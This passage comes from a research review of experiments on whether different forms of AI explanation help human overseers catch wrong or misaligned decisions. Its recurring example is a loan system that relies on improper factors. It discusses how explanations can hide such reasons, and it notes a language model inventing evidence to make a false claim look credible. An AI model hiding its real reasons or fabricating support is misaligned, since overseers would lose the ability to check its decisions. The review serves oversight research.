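| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003), but not reliably more accurate than the "because" group (p = 0.245). The counterfactual and "because" groups differed much more clearly in satisfaction and trust. Warren and colleagues treated the app's answers as correct throughout, so the experiment measured prediction and opinion but not whether people catch wrong decisions.

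The study also did not compare sufficient reasons with counterfactuals, since a "because" sentence only approximates a sufficient reason. In one practice example, Sarah weighed 64 kg and had drunk 4 units over 90 minutes on a full stomach. Four units alone did not guarantee that she would be over the limit, since a much heavier person could drink the same amount and stay under it. A sufficient reason would have to include whichever other facts were needed to rule that out. Warren and colleagues note that the causes people name in causal explanations may be necessary for the outcome or merely sufficient.

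The researchers in this experiment chose cases in which changing a single fact moved the person across the limit, and they used that fact in both kinds of sentence. A fact whose change alone can reverse a decision belongs to every sufficient reason, as shown earlier, and is also a necessary reason by itself. The "because" sentence and the counterfactual therefore gave the same necessary reason, and the counterfactual added a value that would have changed the outcome, so the experiment tested the effects of that value and the wording.

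Four follow-up experiments, with 720 people in total, used the same app and a fictional one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The sentences said, for example, that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, or that she would have been over it if she had drunk more, but no longer gave a new number. People predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind of sentence, but rated the counterfactuals as more helpful.

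When people instead had to say whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions overall. Counterfactuals worked better for cases that were under the limit or safe, but "because" sentences worked better for cases that were over the limit or unsafe. The better sentence was always the one that mentioned the bad outcome, and people may pay more attention to a sentence that mentions danger.

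The last two experiments reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less supposedly put a person over the limit. People then judged new cases without the app's help. Their own knowledge of alcohol made them less likely to follow the alcohol app's faulty logic. Their answers matched it 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the chemical app, and they rated its explanations much less helpful. Whether the explanation said "if" or "because" made no difference. These experiments come closer to testing error detection than a prediction task does, but people did not accept or reject individual decisions, and an app that is always wrong is much easier to distrust than one that is usually right.

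### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual can give a single new value or a range of values. VanNostrand and colleagues tested both in 2024 on 252 people, who imagined that a bank's system had rejected their loan applications. A "point" counterfactual gave one altered application that the system would have approved, such as one with an income of $854. A "region" counterfactual gave a range for every feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the system was certain to approve any application that fell within all the ranges. Participants saw the counterfactuals as a table, a sentence or marks on number lines.

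Twelve questions tested people's understanding. Each required them to identify the change most likely to win approval, make a prediction about an altered application, or identify the feature of an approved application that was closest to causing a rejection. People answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly with ranges and 5.46 with single values. Ranges also increased people's confidence, satisfaction and, to a lesser extent, trust. The format of the explanation (table, sentence or picture) had no clear effect on understanding.

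The ranges contained more of the information needed to answer the questions, so a large difference is unsurprising. These region counterfactuals also combine the two forms of explanation, because they describe changes that would guarantee the opposite decision. A region counterfactual that explains a rejection therefore gives a sufficient condition for approval, and some of the benefit may come from that guarantee.

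VanNostrand and colleagues also deliberately included explanations that ran against common sense, and told participants not to rely on their assumptions about loans. That is reasonable for testing whether people read an explanation correctly, but an overseer needs those assumptions to notice errors. A loan officer who learns that a lower income would have led to approval should use them and ask what is wrong with the system.

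*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested ranges on a task with known answers, in which 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses with an AI's help. One group received no explanation, and the others received SHAP scores, a single-value counterfactual or a range. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's estimate by €50,000.

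People given ranges came closer to the true prices than people given no explanation (p < 0.05), while the other two groups did not differ reliably from either of these. In a later round, participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, without seeing the AI's estimate. Those who had learned with ranges chose the AI's estimate more often than those who had received no explanations, but they were no better at predicting the AI's estimates.

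Röber and colleagues describe ranges as superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. The AI's estimates were generally better than people's own, so anything that moved people's estimates closer to the AI's would have reduced their errors. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, but suggest doing so in future to find out whether the extra reliance was justified.

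Counterfactuals do not always increase reliance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about short passages. A virtual agent suggested answers, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The counterfactual explanation gave the answer the agent ranked second most likely and described how the passage would have to change for that answer to rank first. People rated these explanations as clearer than a list of probabilities, but none of the seven kinds changed how often people followed the agent.

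### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these experiments gave people exactly computed sufficient and necessary reasons for the same decisions and then counted the errors they caught. Such an experiment could be run on a loan system simple enough for a computer to list every reason for every approval.

The rule that approves anyone with at least two of the three advantages is ideal for this comparison. If an applicant has all three, each pair is both a sufficient reason, because having it guarantees approval, and a necessary reason, because losing it would mean refusal. Researchers could give two groups the same facts in different forms. One group would read "her good record and her postcode guaranteed the approval", and the other would read "with a bad record and an ordinary postcode, she would have been refused". Any difference in detection would come from the form, because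 the postcode would appear equally often in both.

Participants would need the bank's written policy on which facts may count, so that they all judged by the same standard. They would flag approvals by any system that uses a forbidden fact and name that fact, which would distinguish people who found the fault from people who were merely suspicious. Other approvals should come from a system that ignores postcodes, including some for applicants who live in the favoured area, so that the researchers could count false alarms and calculate d′ and c. A third group would get no explanation, so that the researchers could test whether either form helps at all.

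The researchers could then repeat the test with the other two loan rules, picking at random among the correct explanations for each approval, so that one form or the other would sometimes omit the postcode. This would show how many errors people miss because of these omissions, and whether a form that people use well loses its advantage when it omits the postcode.

The study would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose people catch 23% of faults with one form of explanation, as they did with wrong recommendations in the loan experiment, and 33% with the other. By a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 310 independent judgements of faulty decisions per group. Cau and Spano had about 144 per group. The real requirement would be higher than 310 because judgements by the same person are not independent.

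## Does comparing the decision with an alternative help?

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's decision with a foil, another decision it could have made in the same case. Some displays also give the overseer arguments for both the foil and the AI's decision. Several experiments have measured whether either approach makes people accept fewer wrong decisions.

### Choosing the foil

Suppose the bank's system can approve a loan, refer it to a senior officer or refuse it, and it picks the decision with the most points. In this invented example, the system gives each decision the following points for one applicant.

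| Fact in the file | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good repayment record | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Favoured postcode | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 0 |

One alternative to compare with approval is the runner-up, referral. The postcode favours referral as much as approval, so a correct answer to "why approve rather than refer?" cites only the record. If the alternative is the opposite verdict, refusal, the answer cites both the record and the postcode. A tool that always compares a decision with the runner-up will therefore hide any improper factor that favours both equally.

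Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that the runner-up depends on how the model sees the task, which may not match how people see it. They propose using the answer that a person is most likely to give. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character, and a model trained on the unaided choices of earlier participants predicted the likely human answer. The score of exercise y for character x is

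f(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

where g(x, y) lists how well the exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and w gives the weight of each item. One set of weights, wₑ, comes from an expert's choices and another from those of lay people. The explanation mentions only the items for which

wₑ ∘ g(x, AI's choice) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil)

is not zero, where ∘ means multiplying the two lists item by item. This is the same subtraction as in the loan table. For example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, and the foil is resistance training. The explanation concedes that resistance training may build more muscle but says that pilates does more for flexibility.

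A likely human error is a sensible foil for teaching people a task. For exposing a misaligned decision, a better foil may be the decision that bank policy would produce. Buçinca and colleagues mention established guidelines as a possible source of foils. Comparing the system's decision with the policy's can show what separates them, but only when they disagree. The wealthy applicant whom the system approves because of her postcode would also get the loan under the policy, so this foil would not reveal that the system relied on her postcode.

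### Explanation as advocacy

Most explanations support the AI's answer whether or not it is right. In one of the experiments below, for example, the researchers told a language model to explain why an answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) compare the overseer to a judge, who should hear arguments from both sides.

Bayes' rule shows how far such an argument should move the reader:

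odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(argument | right) / P(argument | wrong)

The last fraction compares how likely the AI is to produce an argument this good for a right answer and for a wrong one. If the AI can argue equally well for both, the fraction is 1 and reading the argument should not make the reader more confident. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, but were still more likely to agree with an answer that came with an explanation.

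Adding an argument for the other side could help in two ways. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, comparing the two arguments can raise people's sensitivity. Alternatively, the second argument may offset the persuasive effect of the first, so that people reject more answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart. Only the first effect requires the arguments to contain useful information.

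### Explaining the runner-up

Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive in one task and did the same for book reviews in another. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, others also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations of both the answer and the runner-up. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that most favoured each verdict. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

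The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so copying its answers would not have been a good strategy. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy in any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

The overall scores combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people do worse when the AI was wrong. In a pilot study on the beer reviews, this explanation also helped slightly when the AI was right, and also explaining the runner-up answer weakened both effects. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's errors when they saw its answer explained. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who may have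 learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer only when the AI's confidence was below its median. In each set of reviews, these low-confidence cases included seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. The second explanation may have made people suspicious without helping them find the right answer. This design also doesn't help with confident errors, because the overseer sees only the explanation supporting the AI's answer.

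### Arguments for and against

Highlighted words convey only a limited argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to write full arguments for and against claims. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group read a single explanation that said whether the claim was true. Another read arguments for and against the claim, with no verdict.

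The single explanation's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the table shows those claims separately from the rest. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the group averages. An answer counts as a rejection if it contradicts the single explanation's verdict. Some groups did not see that verdict, but the calculation compares all groups on the same claims.

| Shown with the claim | Correct answers where the single explanation was right | Correct answers where it was wrong | d′ | c |
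|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Showing the arguments for and against instead of the single explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the explanation was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right (p = 0.008). Underreliance roughly doubled, from 13% to 27%. Sensitivity was almost the same with both displays, but the criterion was much lower with the two-sided display, as one would expect if the second argument merely offset the first.

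With these rates, the two-sided display does better only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time, assuming misses and false alarms are equally bad. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 12%.

Participants also described how they had reached their judgements. With the two-sided display, 42% of these accounts cited which argument seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments had reached the same conclusion because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was assigned, and participants took this agreement as a sign of the right answer.

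But the model could also make a false claim look credible by inventing evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The argument against the claim gave his actual rank, fifth, but the argument for it listed him as third without support, and some participants believed that. They couldn't tell from the arguments alone which rank was correct, but they could have checked it in a reliable table of managers.

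The Wikipedia passages led to much less overreliance than the single explanation, and the two-sided arguments did not significantly improve on the passages. However, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the single explanation.

### A second model that disagrees

Reingold and colleagues took the opposing argument from a second model that had reached the opposite verdict. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The first model's verdict was wrong on eight. One group saw only the first model's verdict, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third saw those words plus the second model's opposing verdict and the words that supported it. The fourth saw words for and against the first model's verdict, all taken from that model.

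People who saw the second model's dissent accepted fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's words for and against the verdict (p = 0.009), so the benefit did not come only from having more to read. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

Another 45 people judged the same reviews without any AI and got 61% right, which was not reliably different from the other groups. Reingold and colleagues measured how much each group agreed with the first model beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.12 for people who had never seen the model's verdicts and 0.34 for those who saw verdicts with supporting words. People who saw the dissent agreed with the model about as much as those who had never seen its verdicts. The dissent seems to have cancelled the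 AI's influence, leaving people to rely on their own judgement.

Ignoring the first model did no harm in the experiment because the model was right on only 60% of the selected reviews, about the same as unaided people. On the full dataset, it was right 87% of the time, so people who ignored it would be much less accurate.

An overseer could also use the fact that two models disagree as a sign of possible error, without reading either model's argument. When Reingold and colleagues trained a second model in the ordinary way, it disagreed with the first on about 9% of 320 test reviews and corrected 28% to 40% of the first model's 38 errors, depending on the training settings. These figures imply that the first model was wrong on roughly 40% to 55% of the reviews where the models disagreed, but only 8% or 9% of the others.

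Reingold and colleagues also found ways to produce a dissent on nearly any case, for instance by retraining a model on that one case until its verdict flipped. When nearly any case can be given a dissent, having one is no longer a sign that the decision may be wrong, although the argument that comes with it may still be useful.

Comparing the decision with a second model's would help people detect misalignment only if the two models had different goals as well as different errors. If the bank trained two models on past loans scored by profit, both would probably approve the late payer.

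### Anticipating the overseer's own mistake

Buçinca and colleagues tested their predicted foils on 628 people. Participants first chose exercises for five characters without AI help, then for 14 more with an AI that was right on ten of them, and finally for another five without help, to measure what they had learned. One group never had the AI. Another saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, and three saw contrastive explanations with different foils. The results below adjust for scores on the first five characters.

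| Explanation during the main task | Correct when working alone afterwards | Wrong AI suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from contrasts with the predicted human choice than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), but they accepted just as many wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the way they built the AI's errors explains the second result. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most likely human error and contrasted it with the next most likely one, so the right answer never appeared in the comparison. The alternative was generally the worse of the two, so participants who compared them carefully would still have chosen the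 AI's wrong answer.

Another possible reason is that these explanations, although they mentioned an alternative, still argued that the AI's choice was better. Results from the group that chose first support this reading. In earlier experiments, deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance, but it did not do so here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were more persuasive because they said exactly why the participant's own choice was inferior. For example, a loan officer who intended to refuse an application would read why approving it was better.

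Better skills might eventually help overseers catch errors, since people need some standard to check an answer against. But the study measured skill only immediately after the task, and did not test whether people who had learned more caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the most direct test of two-sided explanations with recent language models. The researchers gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, so that participants could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

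Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, although the published rates for two of them fit groups of 24. All participants saw an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth read reasons it might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards, so they were arguments about the answer rather than records of how R1 reached it.

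The paper gives acceptance rates but not d′ or c, so the last two columns are calculated from those rates with the formulas used in the rest of the report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
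| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They say it was the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with no explanation. Their figures contradict this, because the summary and the trace also improved both rates, though the trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

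Measured by d′, every form of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. People who read either one judged about 60% of the answers correctly. The two groups differed in their criterion, which is how readily they accepted an answer, right or wrong. The trace group accepted answers more readily than people who saw no explanation, while the two-sided group accepted them about as readily as those people did. The two-sided group therefore caught more wrong answers than the trace group but also rejected more right ones.

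That still matters to an overseer when missed errors do serious harm. The two-sided explanation seems to have given people as much useful information as the trace without making them more inclined to agree. But its benefit depends on the error rate. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, and the two-sided group caught about one more wrong answer than the trace group for each extra right answer it rejected. If only 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong and the rates stayed the same, overseers with two-sided explanations would catch about 27 of the errors and reject 307 right decisions, while those with traces would catch 23 and reject 238. There would be about 20 extra false alarms for each extra error caught.

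The sample is too small to establish how the conditions rank. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36, and the true margin may be wider because each person made eight judgements. Palod and colleagues do report significance tests, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between problems.

| Two-sided explanation compared with | Outcome | p |
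|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Overall accuracy | 0.032 |
| No explanation | Wrong answers accepted | 0.156 |
| One-sided explanation | Wrong answers accepted | 0.017 |
| Reasoning trace | Overall accuracy | 0.933 |
| Reasoning trace | Wrong answers accepted | 0.139 |
| Reasoning trace | Right answers accepted | 0.072 |

The tests therefore suggest that two-sided explanations are better than one-sided ones at preventing overreliance, but they do not show that two-sided explanations are better than traces. Even the two significant results are uncertain. Palod and colleagues ran 15 tests of this kind and do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. In their simpler comparisons of the rates, the intervals for both results also include the possibility of no difference.

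Still, the results fit those of Si and colleagues. In both experiments, replacing a one-sided explanation with a two-sided one made people less ready to accept the AI's answer, with little or no clear gain in sensitivity. Si and colleagues tested factual claims instead of exam problems and used a much weaker model, so the agreement is more reassuring than a repeat of the same experiment would be.

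### What people prefer

The evidence is mixed on whether people welcome these displays, though Tim Miller's argument that people naturally look for contrasts might suggest that they would. Palod and colleagues asked after each problem whether the explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time for one-sided explanations, the form with which they accepted the most wrong answers. They said yes 72% of the time for two-sided explanations, 64% for summaries and 57% for reasoning traces, the only form that came from the process that produced the answer. People in Bansal and colleagues' experiments were also less likely to call explanations that covered the runner-up useful.

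Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds of explanation in everyday scenarios, including one where a bank's system refuses a loan to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree. A complete explanation lists all the causes. Three contrastive explanations compare Jane with someone who got the loan, with herself at an earlier time when the decision went the other way, or with a hypothetical version of herself. The other two describe similar people who were also refused loans. People did not generally prefer the contrastive explanations or find them easiest to understand, and preferences varied with the person and the situation.

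These participants were imagining decisions about themselves. Jane wants to know why she was refused and perhaps what she could change, while a loan officer wants to know whether the refusal was proper. The study also collected ratings and did not measure how many errors participants caught. It weakens the case for contrastive explanations as a natural default, but it is not evidence against using them to help overseers detect bad decisions.

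### When balance does harm

Showing two arguments of equal length suggests that the question is open. If the AI is nearly always right, most of the doubts this raises will be unfounded, and an officer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop reading the argument against the AI's decision.

A case against the AI's answer also has to include reasons when the answer is right. In one of Palod and colleagues' problems, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The reasons why the answer "might be incorrect" included misapplying a symmetry rule, getting a sign wrong and forgetting a factor of one half. Somebody could make these mistakes, but nothing showed that the AI had made them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell such a list from a real objection.

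People who already know the answer may do worse when they read both sides. On problems that participants said they could solve immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% of the time with a two-sided one. This evidence is weak because, judging from the published percentages, the two-sided group appears to have made only 13 such judgements. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, they did better with both sides, judging correctly 64% of the time compared with 47% without an explanation.

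Designers could reduce the harm by not requiring equally strong arguments for both sides. Participants in Si and colleagues' study made good use of the occasions when the model failed to argue for one side. Instructing the model to write convincing arguments of equal length for both sides removes that clue. Allowing it to answer "I found no serious objection" would preserve the clue, provided it doesn't give that answer just as readily when the decision is wrong. The bank could also show a second argument only when a separately trained model disagrees with the decision, so the officer would know that a second argument means the models disagree.

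Neither change would make two-sided explanations reveal a misaligned reason, because the two sides argue about whether the decision is right, not what produced it. The case for approving the late payer's loan would be that he has always paid in the end, and the case against would be that he pays late. An officer could weigh these fairly and approve the loan without learning that the system favours the applicant because of the penalty charges he pays. To reveal this, the two sides would have to debate the system's reason for approving him, and both would need evidence of how the system works as well as his file.

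## Does showing less help?

Reading arguments on both sides of a decision takes time, and a busy overseer may skim them. A designer could instead show less by listing fewer of the factors behind the decision, leaving a deliberate gap in the explanation for the overseer to fill, or presenting the evidence the AI collected without the AI's verdict.

### Fewer factors

A short list of factors is easier to read, but it may leave out the one that would have given the fault away. The chance that the officer catches a fault is

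P(catch) = P(the display includes the fault) × P(the officer notices it if it is there)

Shortening the list can make the officer more likely to notice a fact that is listed, but it can also make the list less likely to include the fact that matters. Suppose a system uses ten facts, including the postcode. The officer notices the postcode 50% of the time in a list of all ten facts and 80% of the time when it appears in a list of three. The short list then does better only if it includes the postcode in more than 62.5% of the files where the postcode matters. Explanations that are minimal in the logical sense have the same problem, since they can be long and still omit the postcode.

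The second probability may be low however long or short the explanation is. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanation and did not always consider it in detail.

Shortening an explanation also doesn't necessarily make it easier to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Participants used made-up rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one task they checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, which resembles part of an overseer's job. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions.

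| Added to the explanation | Extra seconds per answer, foods | Extra seconds per answer, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out inside the rules, even though writing it out made the lines longer. A bank that replaces several facts with a label such as "high customer value" might therefore save space without saving the officer any time. The label could also hide the penalty charges that make the late payer valuable.

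None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants coped with complexity by taking longer. A loan officer with a long queue may not have time to do that. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of decision aids for clinicians, in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and overreliance. Giving short explanations or none prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

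### A fault in plain sight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model's large errors more often when its explanation is shorter. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants saw the model's weight for each fact, and others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about the apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment.

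Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the weight that caused the error was on their screens. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result (p < 0.001). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people departed from the model's price by similar amounts whether or not they saw the weights.

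The number of facts in the model had little effect on whether people corrected its mistake. But people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its prices. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's prices, and their own price estimates for ordinary apartments were the least accurate.

The shorter display in this experiment omitted nothing, because the two-fact model used only two facts. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having less to read, which barely helped people catch the large error. A designer who cuts a ten-factor explanation down to two can expect no greater benefit, and also risks leaving out the factor that would reveal the fault.

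Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then did no detectable harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than participants who saw no warning, and whether they could see the weights no longer made a clear difference. The short warning helped more than showing the weights did. But someone has to know which cases need a warning, and the late payer's file might look much like any other.

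The weights were useful to the researchers, who used them to see that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. The researchers had time to look for cases where the model would go wrong, while participants had to price one apartment after another. A bank might do better to give the full weights to an auditor than to put them in every file.

### Explanations that are true but incomplete

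An earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), compared two ways of simplifying an explanation, making it less sound and making it less complete. In the paper, an explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it describes the whole system. The researchers gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and scored how well each person understood the recommender. The least sound explanations described a much simpler model than the one that had chosen the songs, citing a single feature such as loudness. The least complete ones left out parts of the process.

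Three of the four highest scores went to people whose explanations were both sound and complete. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. The explanation {record, income} for the original loan applicant is also sound but incomplete, because it omits the postcode.

Participants also could not tell what was wrong with their explanations. Their ratings of soundness and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group with complete but oversimplified explanations even rated them as slightly more sound than complete. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one sheet listed all of its inputs. An officer who cannot tell that a display is incomplete has no reason to ask for the missing information.

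These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. The study measured how well people understood a music recommender in sessions of up to two hours, and nobody had to catch a wrong decision. Still, the results count against the assumption that people cannot cope with detail. Kulesza and colleagues expected the fullest explanations to overload participants and a medium level of detail to work best, but most people with the medium version scored poorly.

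### Leaving a gap on purpose

A gap in an explanation might help if it makes people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone saw an AI's suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

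In both studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better. A partial explanation looks worthwhile only when a full one is unavailable or people will not read it.

People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, gained more from the partial explanations and performed better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had found a similar pattern with other designs that force people to think. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants in the partial-explanation studies engaged when they felt able to work out the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. If overseers do the same, leaving a deliberate gap in the explanation will help least with the decisions they find hardest.

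De Jong adds that most such experiments last a single session. Over months, people may learn to respond to a prompt without thinking, as they do with repeated security warnings. Employers who measure speed may also not tolerate the delay.

In both tasks, people could work out the missing part of the explanation from the problem itself. Anyone can add up the lengths of the links in a network, and a fluent writer can work out why a verb is wrong. But if the display shows {record} and leaves a blank, the officer can't work out from the file that the missing item is the postcode. They could fill the blank with {income}, which a sensible system would have used, and feel that the explanation makes sense.

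### Evidence without the verdict

The third approach keeps the information and removes the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, wrote in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority view served as the right answer.

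The researchers then trained a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the same sentences. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, more often than a typical human rater. But people did better where its confidence was low, so the researchers let the AI decide the confident cases and gave people the rest. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and it was right on about 60% of these.

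The AI's output had five parts, which the researchers could show or hide.

| Part | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's search queries, with links and short extracts |
| Evidence | Passages the AI had selected, quoted word for word |
| Reasoning | The claims in the sentence, and how the evidence bore on each |
| Verdicts | Whether the sentence was accurate, and whether each claim was if the reasoning was also shown |
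| Confidence | A level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)" |

Ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One group had no AI help. One saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the reasoning (always with its evidence), the verdicts and the confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone could search the web on their own, and the displays included repeated warnings that the AI's information could be misleading.

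The table shows the most informative comparisons. The last two columns use the formulas for sensitivity and criterion. An answer counts as a rejection if it contradicts the AI's verdict, even if the rater didn't see that verdict. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the overall accuracies and regression results that Jain and colleagues report.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong | d′ | c |
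|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 0.96 | about 0.60 |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% | about 0.7 | about 0.1 |

(One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without AI help as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.)

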